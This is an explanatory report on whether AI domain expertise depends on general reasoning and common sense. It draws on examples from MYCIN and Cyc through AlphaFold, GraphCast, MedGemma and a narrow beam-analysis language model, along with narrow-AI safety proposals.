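# Does domain expertise in AI depend on general reasoning and world knowledge?

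## What it means for expertise to depend on general ability

Domain expertise in AI is reliable competence at the tasks of one field, such as diagnosis, contract review or protein structure prediction. The models with the most expertise tend to be good at many other things too. A system that can find the bug in a program, for example, can usually also summarise a novel or plan a holiday. Researchers disagree about whether expertise requires this breadth or whether the breadth is a by-product of how companies build models. If expertise does require it, nobody could build a competent medical, legal, coding or scientific model that lacked broad common sense, command of language and general reasoning.

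Whether expertise depends on general ability may vary by field. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that predicts the shapes of proteins and of the molecules that bind to them. A user supplies the sequence of building blocks in each chain, any chemical modifications and a short code for each small molecule, and the model returns coordinates for the atoms. It learned from the Protein Data Bank, an archive of known molecular structures. The task requires no English and no facts about human beings. By contrast, the input to a model that advises a doctor on a patient may include a referral letter, a nurse's note that the patient has stopped coming to appointments, and the patient's own account of what hurts. People call both systems specialists, but only the medical one has to read free text about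 people.

### Expertise, reasoning and common sense

General reasoning is the ability to draw inferences, plan and check steps on problems from many fields, including unfamiliar ones. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) adapts the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a leading psychological theory of human abilities, into a set of tests for AI. Its closest equivalent to general reasoning is "on-the-spot reasoning", which covers problems that require more than learned habits. It includes deduction, planning and working out what another person believes.

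World knowledge means facts about people, things and events outside the field in question, so what counts as world knowledge depends on the field. The powers of Iran's Guardian Council, for example, are world knowledge for a medical model but domain knowledge for a model of Iranian constitutional law. Common sense is the everyday part of world knowledge, together with the simple inferences people draw from it without training. Hendrycks and colleagues test it with questions such as what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete, or whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread.

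A model can evidently store a great many facts while reasoning poorly about new problems. On a scale devised by Hendrycks and colleagues, where each broad ability is worth ten points, OpenAI's GPT-4 from 2023 scored eight for general knowledge and zero for on-the-spot reasoning. GPT-5, from 2025, scored nine and seven. These scores don't show whether a model can reason well with few facts.

Psychologists also distinguish expertise from general knowledge in people. *Measuring Domain-Specific Knowledge* quotes a definition of expertise as specialised knowledge that "not all members of a society are expected to have". According to *Knowledge Is Power for Medical Assistants*, acquiring vocational knowledge in one field is unrelated, or even negatively related, to acquiring it in another. This tells us little about AI, because every trainee medical assistant starts the course with about eighteen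 years of common sense, so researchers studying people never observe expertise growing without it.

Weiner, Schwartz and colleagues (2022) give an example of a doctor using these abilities in *Effect of Electronic Health Record Clinical Decision Support on Contextualization of Care*, a trial of software meant to help doctors fit treatment to patients' lives. A patient loses control of their diabetes. The doctor notices, asks about it, learns that the patient injects their own insulin and has deteriorating eyesight, and prescribes prefilled syringes.

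Noticing the problem takes domain expertise, because the doctor has to know what the laboratory value measures and how large a rise matters. Choosing what to ask takes general reasoning, because a dose that is too low, an infection and missed injections could each raise blood sugar, and the doctor needs a question that distinguishes them. The doctor then finds the likely cause through common sense. People with poor sight struggle to read the fine marks on a syringe, so the patient is probably not getting the prescribed dose. Choosing the remedy takes domain expertise again, because the doctor must know which insulins come in prefilled syringes. An adviser who could not do the middle two steps would have only the numbers to go on, and might well recommend a higher dose.

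Weiner and colleagues estimate that life circumstances bear on care in roughly 40 to 50% of patient presentations, and they report that clinicians address those circumstances 60 to 70% of the time. Across the 452 recorded visits in their trial, the odds that a warning sign would improve were about twice as high when the care plan took the patient's circumstances into account. This is only an association, and the trial's software did not itself improve outcomes, but it suggests that the common-sense part of the job has medical consequences.

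Other cases depend on less obvious world knowledge, and they show how hard it is to say where a field ends. *Pseudo-Hyperaldosteronism After the Ingestion of Licorice Tea* (Guarneri and Al-Kai, 2026) describes a 44-year-old woman who came to an emergency department with dangerously low potassium. A detailed dietary history revealed that she had been drinking about two litres of licorice tea a day for a year. Knowing how licorice causes this is medical knowledge. *A life-threatening case of pseudo-aldosteronism secondary to excessive liquorice ingestion* (McHugh, Nagabathula and Kyithar, 2021) explains that the active ingredient blocks an enzyme, which leaves the hormone cortisol free to over-stimulate the receptors that govern salt balance. But knowing that licorice is also found in foods, soft drinks and herbal medicines is closer to knowing what shops sell. A developer who wanted a medical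 model without world knowledge would have to decide whether to count facts about licorice tea as medical knowledge.

### How developers make a specialist

A general model is one trained on broad data that people can use for many kinds of task. A specialist model is one trained or adapted for a single field. Developers build specialist models in several quite different ways.

The most direct method is to train a model from scratch on data from the field alone, as with AlphaFold 3 or, among language models, PubMedBERT. *Large Language Models for History, Philosophy, and Sociology of Science* (2025) notes that this gives the model a vocabulary fitted to the field's technical terms, but requires too much data and computing power for most projects in those disciplines.

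Pretraining is the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text from a large and varied collection. In continued pretraining, a developer takes a general model and extends that stage with text from a particular field. The added data can cause negative transfer, where training on one kind of data leaves a model worse at another than it would have been otherwise.

Fine-tuning is usually shorter and more targeted than pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on curated examples of questions with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and training reinforces the ones that score highly. *ADEPT* (2025) associates this method with refining reasoning and decision-making.

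In distillation, a "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a "teacher", which is often larger. The teacher may be a specialist. *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026) starts with Qwen3-8B, a small general model, and trains it on questions and answers without worked reasoning in fields such as chemistry and physics. It then transfers the reasoning produced by the resulting specialists to another model.

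Pruning deletes parts of a network. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) scored each part by how much removing it would change the network's error on the target task. They deleted the parts with the lowest scores, then gave the remaining network some extra training to recover lost performance.

Retrieval can give a model information about a field without changing the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A search component finds relevant passages in a library of field documents, such as drug guidelines or case law, and adds them to the model's input alongside the user's question. *Survey of Specialized Large Language Model* (2025) describes a system that gained 4.7 points on a question-answering test this way, with the model's parameters unchanged.

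Most AI products called specialist are built from a general model and still contain one. Michaud and colleagues observe that developers of domain-specific models typically fine-tune a general model, with some notable exceptions. *DBES* (2026) describes this as a "general-then-specialized" pathway. Clinical tools built on language models are a familiar example.

Google's MedGemma shows that a model can specialize in medicine and keep most of its general ability. Sellergren, Kazemzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*, built it on Gemma 3, a general model that handles text and images. They first tuned the part that processes images, using a training mixture that was 2% medical images. For the versions that accept images, they then continued pretraining on a mixture that was about 12% medical data, and finished with distillation from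 a larger model and reinforcement learning. They kept most of the data in this extra pretraining non-medical to preserve general ability, and found only minor losses on general tests.

Narrowing means turning a general model into one meant to be competent in only one field. The model's residual general capability is what it can still do outside that field. MedGemma specializes in medicine, but nobody has narrowed it in this sense. Its success is therefore poor evidence either way about whether medical expertise depends on general ability, because there is no version without that ability to compare it with.

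### Dependence in use, in learning and in cost

The claim that expertise depends on general ability can mean at least three things, and much of the disagreement about it comes from confusing them.

Dependence in use means that the expert task calls on general abilities each time someone does it. The diabetes case is one example, and *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence on a larger scale. The researchers gave the records of 277 patients in the north-west of England to gpt-oss-120b, a general model from OpenAI, and an experienced clinician graded its advice. The model flagged every patient who had a medication problem, but it got all the problems and the remedy right for only 46.9% of patients. Among 178 failures, lapses in contextual reasoning outnumbered factual errors by six to one. Typically,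 the model applied a standard guideline without adjusting it to the patient, or misjudged how care works in practice. The clinician saw the same records as the model, so missing information does not explain the gap. The study is limited by its reliance on a single grader, and a model that knew less pharmacology would presumably have made more factual errors. Still, the study indicates that, for a model that already knows its drugs, the hard part of the task is fitting that knowledge to a particular person.

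Dependence in learning means that a model needs general training to acquire a skill, though it may not need the general abilities to use that skill afterwards. In a clean but artificial example, Michaud and colleagues trained small networks to determine whether the number of ones at sixteen chosen positions in a string of ones and zeros was odd or even. Of 40 networks trained only on this task, none learned it within two billion examples. When the training data also included four easier tasks, each covering four of the sixteen positions, 27 of 40 succeeded, most of them within about 200 million examples. The likely reason is that the networks solved the easier tasks first and then combined the results. The finished network may never be used for the easier tasks, but it probably would not have learned the hard one without them. Michaud and colleagues call the task "fairly contrived" and point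 out that self-driving cars do not need training on a broad body of text.

Dependence in cost, the weakest of the three claims, means that a model could learn the skill from narrow data, but starting from a general model takes less data or money. Sellergren and colleagues say they continued from Gemma 3's existing checkpoints (saved copies of the partly trained model) because this reduced the computing they needed. Michaud and colleagues found that they could make a small model specialised in Python programming by pruning and retraining an existing general model, using far less data than training a new one to the same standard. Their comparison assumes that the general model already exists. The saving would be smaller if the specialist's builder also had to train the general model.

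Evidence for one of these claims does not establish the others. Nearly every developer starts from a general model, which shows that doing so is cheaper, but a developer with enough money or field data might manage without one. Even if a skill requires broad training, the finished model may not have to keep that breadth, since pruning or some better method might remove it afterwards. Conversely, a finished model may need common sense without needing broad training. A medical adviser routinely has to understand remarks about failing eyesight and absent relatives, but clinical notes are full of such remarks. A model trained on enough of them might learn the common sense it needs without seeing a novel or a news report, though this would have to be tested.

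Comparisons between finished medical and general models are even weaker evidence of whether expertise depends on general ability. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* found that most medical models did no better than several general ones. It cautions against concluding that medical fine-tuning is ineffective, because the models also differed in generation, training scale and overall capability. A medical model fine-tuned from a general one also has general ability, so comparing the two does not test how a model performs without it.

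Whether and how expertise depends on general ability matters for rules that would restrict advanced AI but permit narrow systems. Such rules appeal partly because, as Michaud and colleagues suggest, narrow systems may have fewer dangerous capabilities and be easier to check. If a system needs general ability to use its expertise, a medical model useful enough to exempt would keep much of what the rule meant to exclude. If it needs general ability only to learn that expertise, somebody must still train a general model before anyone can cut it down to a narrow one. If the dependence is only a matter of cost, permitted specialist systems would be more expensive but still possible.

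Researchers take three positions on this question. The first is that expertise requires breadth, because real tasks repeatedly require common sense and knowledge that no syllabus lists. The second, which *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) names, is that developers can build narrow expertise from a field's own validated data. The third is that an expert model needs general reasoning but few facts from outside its field, since it can look most of them up.

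## The view that experts need common sense and broad knowledge

The view that expertise requires breadth began in the 1980s as a criticism of expert systems, programs that held specialists' knowledge of one field as hand-written rules. In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, McCarthy (1984) granted that these programs often performed very impressively in their own fields. But he thought that hardly any of them had the common sense of an ordinary person, and that this made them "brittle", meaning that they were hard to extend beyond their original scope and usually did not indicate when a case fell outside it.

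### MYCIN and the cholera patient

McCarthy's main example was MYCIN, a program from the 1970s that advised doctors on treating meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. It asked for the patient's name, sex and age, then about suspected organisms, sites of infection, symptoms and laboratory results, and finally recommended a course of antibiotics. It printed whole English sentences but accepted only single words or standard phrases in reply, so it never had to interpret free text.

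MYCIN's knowledge consisted of rules, each with a pattern and an action. In a simplified rule, the pattern might be a particular organism in the blood, and the action might be to recommend a particular drug. The program compared a rule's pattern with the facts it had collected about the case. If they matched, it filled in the rule's variables from those facts and carried out the action; otherwise, it tried another rule. This process produced both the program's questions and its advice.

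A program's ontology is the set of things its variables can stand for, and it limits what the program can have information about. MYCIN's ontology covered bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not doctors, hospitals, illness or death. Patients were not really part of it either, because although MYCIN collected many facts about the current patient, none of its variables could stand for a patient, and it never compared one patient with another. McCarthy thought this would make it difficult to modify MYCIN to learn from experience.

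When used as intended, MYCIN still scored better than medical students, interns and practising physicians, and about as well as experts in bacterial disease who worked in the same way as the program. This restriction on the experts presumably helped MYCIN, because they could not use much of what they would notice at a bedside.

MYCIN failed in cases near the limits of its expertise. Given a patient with cholera bacteria in his intestines, it would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but cholera causes severe fluid loss, and the patient would probably die long before the course was over.

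Under the heading *Common Sense Knowledge*, McCarthy connected this failure with how the program handled time. MYCIN's rules went from facts about the patient to a treatment without predicting the treatment's effects. The doctors who supplied the rules had thought about those effects, but the program contained only their conclusions. It could not predict when a patient was likely to go home or what might go wrong with penicillin. Cholera is harder still because the antibiotic kills the bacteria while the damaged intestines lose fluid. McCarthy called representing such concurrent events a major unsolved problem.

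A developer could have fixed the cholera case by adding a rule about replacing fluids. But McCarthy doubted that such rules could represent common sense adequately, because each one ties a fact to a single procedure. People who know that colliding objects often make a noise can use that fact to make a noise, avoid making one, explain one, or predict that the dog will bark when an intruder steps on the gravel. A developer writing rules like MYCIN's would have to anticipate each use separately. MYCIN also lacked facts about people, such as that a patient may refuse a bad-tasting medicine until someone convinces him that he needs it.

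### The knowledge principle and the breadth hypothesis

Three years later, Edward Feigenbaum and Douglas Lenat, two champions of expert systems, supported the view. Feigenbaum had helped build Dendral, a program that worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements, and Lenat had written programs that searched for new mathematical concepts. *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (Lenat and Feigenbaum, 1987) begins with their "knowledge principle" that a system performs complex tasks well mainly because of its specific knowledge about the field.

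Lenat and Feigenbaum illustrated this with a compound whose atoms Dendral could in theory connect in 42.9 million ways. Rules about how many bonds each atom can form reduced the candidates to 14.7 million, rules of thumb for reading mass spectra to 1.28 million, and first principles of chemistry to 1.07 million. Rules for interpreting nuclear magnetic resonance measurements then left just one. This appears to favour narrow expertise, because the first principles removed only about 16% of the candidates remaining at that stage, while the more specialised rules after them removed almost all the rest. However, these shares depend on the order in which the program applied its knowledge. They also estimated that for many useful tasks a program needs only 50 to 1,000 rules to become competent, and about as many again to get most of the way to full expertise.

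They nevertheless argued that specific knowledge was not enough for unforeseen situations. According to their breadth hypothesis, intelligent performance often requires a problem solver to fall back on increasingly general knowledge or draw analogies with specific knowledge from distant fields. They compared an expert system's competence to a high plateau that ends in a cliff. Human experts have limits too, but their plateau is wider and its slope gentler because layers of more general knowledge lie beneath their specialised knowledge. For example, an engineer facing an unfamiliar faulty circuit can try general electronics, then think of the circuit as plumbing and look for leaks, then switch the device off and on, and finally hit it.

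In one of their examples, an expert system schedules jobs for a factory's milling machine, and someone accidentally drills a hole through the machine's base plate. Most people would see that the machine can still handle large parts but not small ones that might fall through the hole. A typical expert system cannot adapt because it represents the machine at one fixed level of detail, which leaves out the base plate. In another example, a program for diagnosing skin disease concludes that an old car with reddish spots has measles. The 1987 paper presents this as hypothetical, but Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* (2023), an obituary of Lenat, reports that a program did give his Chevrolet that diagnosis.

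A broader argument comes from language. The grammar of "I saw the Statue of Liberty flying over New York" doesn't show who was flying, so a reader has to know who is likely to fly. Lenat and Feigenbaum thought that a program could store the background needed for any particular text, but that the next page would always require more. If they were right, the same is true in every field whose cases are described in ordinary prose, including medicine and law.

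McCarthy gave a legal example in the part of his lecture on *Common Sense Reasoning*. A customer orders a bird cage, receives one without a top and refuses to pay because the bird might fly away. A judge will side with the customer, even though the contract never mentioned flying. If the cage has a top and the customer refuses to pay in full because the bird is a penguin and doesn't need one, the judge will side with the builder, unless the customer had said that the bird couldn't fly. A legal model that contained all of contract law but no facts about birds could not tell the two disputes apart.

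Lenat and Feigenbaum acknowledged that the breadth hypothesis had less evidence behind it than the knowledge principle. The part about falling back on general knowledge is easy to believe and to illustrate, but the part about drawing analogies with distant fields is more doubtful. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, suggested that a doctor who was stuck might think of treatment as warfare and so think of containing the infection. They conceded that it was difficult to present an example of this kind "that doesn't appear contrived".

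McCarthy, a leading advocate of common sense, read a draft of the 1987 paper and replied that his own lecture had dealt with the breadth hypothesis under another name. McCarthy (1987) asked whether developers could teach MYCIN about events in time by adding rules, or would have to rewrite it with a new ontology. He guessed that it needed a new foundation but that the existing rules could move onto it more or less intact. If so, expert knowledge and common sense are separable, even though the program needs both to handle a case like cholera. He could see how planning would help a program with MYCIN's goals, but he was unclear about where fundamental bacteriology would.

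McCarthy's other challenge was combining separate pieces of knowledge. A system might know about horses and about children's birthday parties but have no information connecting them. If someone proposed bringing a horse to a party, the system would have to work out whether the horse suits the children's ages, what to do with frightened children, and whether the others should watch while each child rides. McCarthy thought this required logic or something equivalent, not just a large store of facts, which makes general reasoning a separate requirement from world knowledge.

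### Cyc

Lenat had already started trying to supply the missing breadth in 1984, when he began Cyc, a project to write down common sense by hand in a logical language that a program could reason with. His team went through an encyclopedia sentence by sentence, recording what each writer had assumed readers already knew. If a text said that factories consume coke to turn ore into metal, for instance, they would record that coke and ore must each be worth less than metal, and then the general rule that the products of commercial processes are worth more than their inputs. Lenat (1995) gives other entries: you have to be awake to eat, and half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table isn't a table.

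Lenat and Feigenbaum expected that fewer than a million frames, or structured descriptions of concepts, would make a significant difference. They estimated that writing them would take about 200 person-years of work, $50 million and a decade. After that, they expected the system to learn faster by reading than from people typing in knowledge, and later to do its own research. They based this schedule on the claim that a system that starts with little knowledge cannot learn much quickly.

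The project took far longer. In *Cyc* (2025), Liu counts 40 years, 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years and $200 million, and finds no evidence that the result has general intelligence. According to Stanford Magazine, when the computer scientist Vaughan Pratt questioned the system in 1994, he found that its knowledge included the fact that soup comes in eight-ounce quantities but not that people die without food. Few other outsiders could test it. The software developer Stephen Wolfram writes in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (2023) that Lenat promised him access several times and never provided it.

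Cyc found commercial customers, and one of its reported successes is the kind the breadth hypothesis predicts. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reports that Cyc flagged possible insider dealing. An organisational chart showed that two people had sat next to each other several years earlier, and Cyc inferred that they knew each other. That inference requires no financial expertise. However, this is a single anecdote, and a developer could have added the same rule to an ordinary fraud detector.

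One way of supplying common sense failed, but experts may still need it. Wolfram fully agreed with Lenat that AI needs a great deal of knowledge about the world. But he thought language models had learned much of it, along with some logic, from patterns in text, and could probably generate many of the statements that Lenat's team had entered by hand. Lenat and Feigenbaum had already considered and dismissed this approach, including "If only our neural net were big enough" in their list of wishful thoughts in AI.

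### The view in the age of language models

In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023), written at the end of Lenat's life, Lenat and Marcus argued that language models still had too little common sense. They reported that ChatGPT wrote that Romeo commits suicide at the end of the play, and then that there was no way to know whether he dies during it. It also gave a wrong answer when asked whether Vladimir Putin believes that cats can breathe. They blamed a poor grasp of everyday life and of how the world works, and proposed combining language models with a system like Cyc. Their examples come from mid-2023 models, and general models have improved enormously since then without any such combination. If anything, this improvement fits the view that experts need common sense, because the models became better at expert work over the same period in which they became better at everyday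 questions.

The modern argument is based on that pattern. Michaud and colleagues open their study of narrow AI by observing that the most competent systems in any given domain are general ones, and that the best models at mathematics and coding also know about Roman history and home cooking. A defender of breadth can add that real cases, like those of the failing eyesight and the licorice tea, require facts from outside the field. Nobody can list those facts in advance, so on this view a developer who wants a reliable specialist has to include nearly everything.

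The fact that the best systems are general models is weak evidence that expertise depends on breadth. Companies have put most of their money, data and computing power into general models, so these would probably lead in many fields even if breadth contributed nothing to expertise. The claim is also too sweeping, since AlphaFold 3 predicts the shapes of molecules without knowledge of unrelated subjects. Separating the effect of breadth from that of scale requires experiments that vary only the training data.

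The argument from real cases is better, but it supports common sense much more than broad knowledge. An adviser on cholera needs to know that processes take time and that people can die before a treatment works. None of the examples from medicine, law or the factory requires knowledge of Roman history. Lenat and Feigenbaum themselves guessed that a system would need only 20 to 50% of the million or so things that everyone knows. They also thought it worth building "workstations" for lawyers or botanists, with a top layer of very general knowledge and detail in only one field. Such a system would be broader than MYCIN but much narrower than today's general models.

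### Who has to supply the common sense

McCarthy's evidence leaves open whether the program itself must have common sense. He wrote that MYCIN does reasonably well without it, provided that the user has some and understands the program's limitations. A doctor who reads the advice about tetracycline will presumably know that the diarrhoea needs treatment too, and look elsewhere for how to treat it. After the lecture, an audience member proposed that at least two of the three actors, the program, the physician and the patient, needed common sense to keep the patient safe. McCarthy answered that the physician was supposed to supply it, that it was "not clear" whether MYCIN needed it as well, and that chess programs had none.

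McCarthy asked experts whether it would be appropriate to sell MYCIN to doctors for use on their own computers. They disagreed about how far to rely on the physician. Some said yes, if somebody kept it up to date with new diseases and drugs. Others thought it was nowhere near usable outside experiments, because it could not detect its own limitations. McCarthy suspected that this second opinion came partly from programmers' habit of assuming that users are idiots.

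A doctor's common sense is a better safeguard against some errors than others. Advice to treat cholera with an antibiotic alone is obviously incomplete. But advice to raise the diabetes patient's insulin dose would look reasonable, and only a doctor who thought to ask about eyesight would discover that it was wrong. The user also has to listen to the patient, decide which complaints matter and turn them into the single words that MYCIN accepts, all before the program starts. The program could do without common sense partly because a person had already used theirs to prepare its input.

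Brittleness matters less where developers can control a program's inputs. Lenat and Feigenbaum listed kinds of task their principles did not cover, including perception, movement and anything for which an adequate algorithm already exists, and they credited narrow expert systems with over a thousand profitable applications. Control over inputs can also address McCarthy's complaint that programs don't recognise their own limitations. MYCIN had no information about the bacterium that causes Legionnaires' disease, which researchers understood only after the program was finished, and it responded to the name with "unrecognized response", which was unhelpful but safe. It did accept the cholera bacterium, even though intestinal infections were outside its subject, but a simple check on the site of infection would have prevented this. No such check would catch the hole in the milling machine, because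 none of the scheduling program's inputs describes the base plate.

The case for breadth is therefore strongest for systems that read free text, encounter unusual situations and act without supervision. A rule could avoid much of the problem by exempting only narrow systems that take fixed inputs and whose output goes to a professional. The cost of using these systems would include the professional's time, and the exemption would not cover a medical model that patients consult on their own.

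## The view that expertise can be built without general ability

Some systems that play Go, forecast the weather or predict the shapes of proteins match or beat the best human experts, while containing almost no information from outside their field. These systems are the best evidence that expertise can be narrow.

### Go, weather and proteins

Go is a game in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 board to surround territory. AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, takes the position of the stones as input and returns a move. One neural network picks out promising moves, another estimates which side is winning, and a search procedure uses both to examine possible continuations. DeepMind first trained the program to predict human experts' moves, using about 30 million positions from recorded games, and then improved it through self-play. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee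 Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one. AlphaGo Zero, a version from the following year, learned from self-play alone, with no human knowledge of Go beyond the rules and no knowledge of any other subject. It won 100 games to none against the version that had beaten Lee.

Weather forecasting is a more useful example, because it was already a scientific profession. The traditional method is to simulate the atmosphere by solving equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture. DeepMind's GraphCast, from 2023, instead learned to forecast from 39 years of past weather, without using those equations. It takes the state of the global atmosphere now and six hours ago, including temperature, wind, humidity and pressure at about a million points on a grid, and predicts the state six hours from now. Feeding each prediction back in extends the forecast to ten days.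 GraphCast was more accurate than the leading physics-based forecast on about 90% of 1,380 combinations of variable, altitude and lead time, and it produced a forecast in less than a minute on a single chip.

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which produces that physics-based forecast, began running its own learned model as part of its regular service in February 2025. In November 2025, Google released WeatherNext 2, which generates hundreds of scenarios from one starting point.

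These models still rely on physics indirectly. Nobody measures the whole atmosphere every six hours, so the record of past weather is a reconstruction in which a physics-based model fills the gaps between observations. Each new forecast also starts from such a reconstruction. The learned model can be narrow partly because other people's broader scientific knowledge went into its data.

AlphaFold 2, the predecessor of AlphaFold 3, made the series famous. To predict a protein's structure, it compares the protein's sequence with those of related proteins in other species, because parts of a protein that touch each other tend to evolve together. In a 2020 contest to predict structures that laboratories had measured but not yet published, its typical error was about one ångström, less than the width of an atom, compared with nearly three for the next best method. AlphaFold 2 also attaches a confidence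 score to each part of its prediction, which partly addresses McCarthy's complaint that narrow programs do not indicate their own limits. Later models have added related tasks. Boltz-2, which researchers at MIT and the company Recursion released in 2025, also estimates how strongly a small molecule will bind to a protein.

The three fields share four features. Inputs always come in the same format, so the system never has to work out what someone meant. There is a measurable target, such as the winner of a game or the weather that actually occurred, and training can compare the system's output with it millions of times. Data is plentiful, either because the system can generate its own games or because scientists have spent decades collecting measurements. None of the tasks involves reading open text, which Lenat and Feigenbaum thought required endless background knowledge. A dispute over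 a bird cage has none of these features. Its facts are described in prose, lawyers may disagree about the right outcome, and there are few similar cases.

Narrow systems can also be unreliable within their own field. In 2023 an amateur beat KataGo, a leading Go program similar in design to AlphaGo, in 14 of 15 games. He slowly encircled a group of stones, a tactic that another computer program had discovered and that a competent human opponent would have noticed. Broader training might not have prevented these losses, but they show that superhuman average performance does not guarantee reliable competence.

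Still, these systems show that some expertise doesn't depend on general ability. They didn't need broad knowledge to learn, and they don't use it when they run. It is harder to tell whether the same approach works for tasks that involve language.

### A language model that only analyses beams

*Monotropic Artificial Intelligence* argues that expertise can be built without general ability. The name comes from monotropism, a theory of autism in which some people concentrate their attention on a few interests instead of spreading it over many. The paper cites AlphaFold 2 and GraphCast as precedents and proposes building similarly specialized language models.

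A language model counts as monotropic if it meets four conditions:

- **Intentional domain restriction:** its developer deliberately trains it mostly or entirely on data from one well-defined field.
- **Depth over breadth:** the developer aims for the best possible performance in that field and accepts poor performance, or none, elsewhere.
- **Grounded knowledge:** the training data comes from validated physical, mathematical or logical models.
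- **Bounded competence:** the model behaves predictably within its field and is openly incompetent outside it, ideally declining to answer.

One argument for such models is that a network that uses all its capacity for one field should do better there than a network of the same size that covers thousands. The paper acknowledges that this assumes the fields are largely independent. If learning mathematics also makes a model better at engineering, the broader network might do better.

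The paper also makes a safety argument, which writes the expected harm from a model as E[H] = Σ P(d) × ε(d) × H(d), summed over all fields d. P(d) is the chance that a question belongs to field d, ε(d) is the model's error rate in that field, and H(d) is the harm that a wrong answer does there. If a model refuses every question outside its own field, only that field's term is left in the sum. The arithmetic is correct, but it treats refusals as harmless, which they are not if a patient urgently needed an answer. It also assumes that the model actually refuses the questions outside its field.

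The paper's test case is Mini-Enedina, a model with 37.5 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a large general model. It analyses the rotating shafts that transmit power in machines, using Timoshenko beam theory, a standard method for calculating how beams bend and shear. The easiest problems are about how far a shaft deflects, harder ones are about stress, and the hardest are about fatigue, meaning damage from repeated loading.

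The developers generated 60,000 problems in Portuguese, each with Python code that solves it and the numerical results. They discarded any example that failed their checks, which included comparison with exact solutions where these were known. They then trained the model from scratch on this material, about 621 million tokens (words, parts of words or symbols), and tested it on 6,000 problems they had held back.

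Mini-Enedina achieved a perplexity of 1.08 and a structural validity of 100%. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perfect predictor would score 1, and a score of 1.08 means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 93%. A structural validity of 100% means every answer had the required form.

Neither figure shows that the engineering is right. Much of each answer is standard code and formatting that is easy to predict, and the paper acknowledges that perplexity is probably higher on the informative parts. The difference could be large. For example, if digits made up 5% of the tokens and all the uncertainty fell on them, the model would typically give the right digit a probability of only about 21%. A perfectly structured answer can also contain the wrong safety factor.

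The paper reports a score of 100% for "numerical grounding", but it doesn't define the term. It might mean the final numbers match the solver's to within some tolerance, or only that they are consistent with the problem. No engineer assessed the answers. On the hardest problems, the model ended its answer correctly only 85% of the time.

The evidence on behaviour outside the field is weaker still. When the developers asked about history, literature and general physics, the model repeated itself and produced nothing coherent. They describe this failure without scoring it, and they admit that they would prefer an explicit refusal. They argue that the failure is at least obvious to the user, which is fair for a question about a novel. A question just outside the field is more dangerous, such as one about a shaft made of a material that the theory does not cover. The model might answer it with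 a well-formatted but wrong analysis, much as MYCIN did for cholera.

Mini-Enedina shows that a small network can learn to produce long technical documents, including working notation and some Portuguese, without training on general text. This is evidence that learning domain expertise does not depend on general ability, at least where the language follows templates. It does not show that narrow training is better, because the developers did not compare the model with a general one fine-tuned on the same problems. They call this comparison a priority for future work.

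The approach may also be hard to extend to other professions. Mini-Enedina could have 60,000 validated answers because a program that solves these problems already existed, and an engineer with access to that program could run it instead of using the model. No program generates correct diagnoses or judgments on demand. Elsewhere the paper relaxes its condition on data to allow curated measurements and expert-checked knowledge. This would allow a medical model, but expert-checked accounts of real patients would include the everyday facts that a narrow model is supposed to do without.

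### Proposals that rely on narrow AI

Several writers have based plans for safer AI on the idea that specialised systems can provide much of what people want from general ones, though they interpret this idea differently.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed "comprehensive AI services", a model in which a large collection of systems, each providing a particular service, could eventually perform almost any task. One of those services would be developing new services, so the collection could keep expanding without any single system being a general agent with goals of its own. Drexler separates developing a system from using it. An online translator, for instance, does not need to contain the machinery that trained it. In this report's terms, he allows that expertise may depend on general ability during learning but denies that it must also do so during use.

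But Drexler limits a system's task, not its knowledge. His main example is translation. The task is only to turn text in one language into text in another, but he thinks a translator would ideally draw on psychology, history, chemistry and much else, because people want texts on those subjects translated. He also cites a Google system that handled 12 language pairs with a model no larger than the one for a single pair, and performed nearly as well as the best single-pair models. It represented sentences with the same meaning in similar ways whatever their language, which suggests that it was learning something more general than how to translate each pair.

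Drexler expects a module for translating chemistry textbooks to benefit from training on mathematics, so he doubts that the most efficient systems will have sharp boundaries between fields. He leaves open how many other tasks resemble translation. His proposal therefore supports limiting what AI systems do, but gives little support to the idea that they can be experts without world knowledge.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, makes a related case for "tool AI" in Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*. He classifies systems by three properties: autonomy, generality and intelligence, or how capable they are at their tasks. An automated bidder in an auction has autonomy, a small language model has generality, and AlphaGo has intelligence. Aguirre considers systems with just one property the least worrying and those with two more useful but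 riskier. He would prohibit systems with all three, at least until somebody can guarantee that they are safe.

He observes that some of the most capable systems, including those for scientific prediction and games, are narrow and need far less computing power than his proposed limits would allow. A system that answers questions on every subject could also count as a "tool" in his sense if it took no actions of its own and people kept control of the important decisions. For the autonomous parts of a system, he wants guarantees like those in other safety-critical industries, including a justified estimate of the probability of failure.

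Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), took a much stricter position. In 2023 he called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, but said he might allow one exception for AI trained solely to solve problems in biology and biotechnology. Developers could not train these systems on text from the internet, and would have to stop training before the systems started "talking or planning". He added that he would drop the exception at once if it complicated the halt. AlphaFold 2 would easily qualify for the exception, but MedGemma would not because its language ability comes from a general model.

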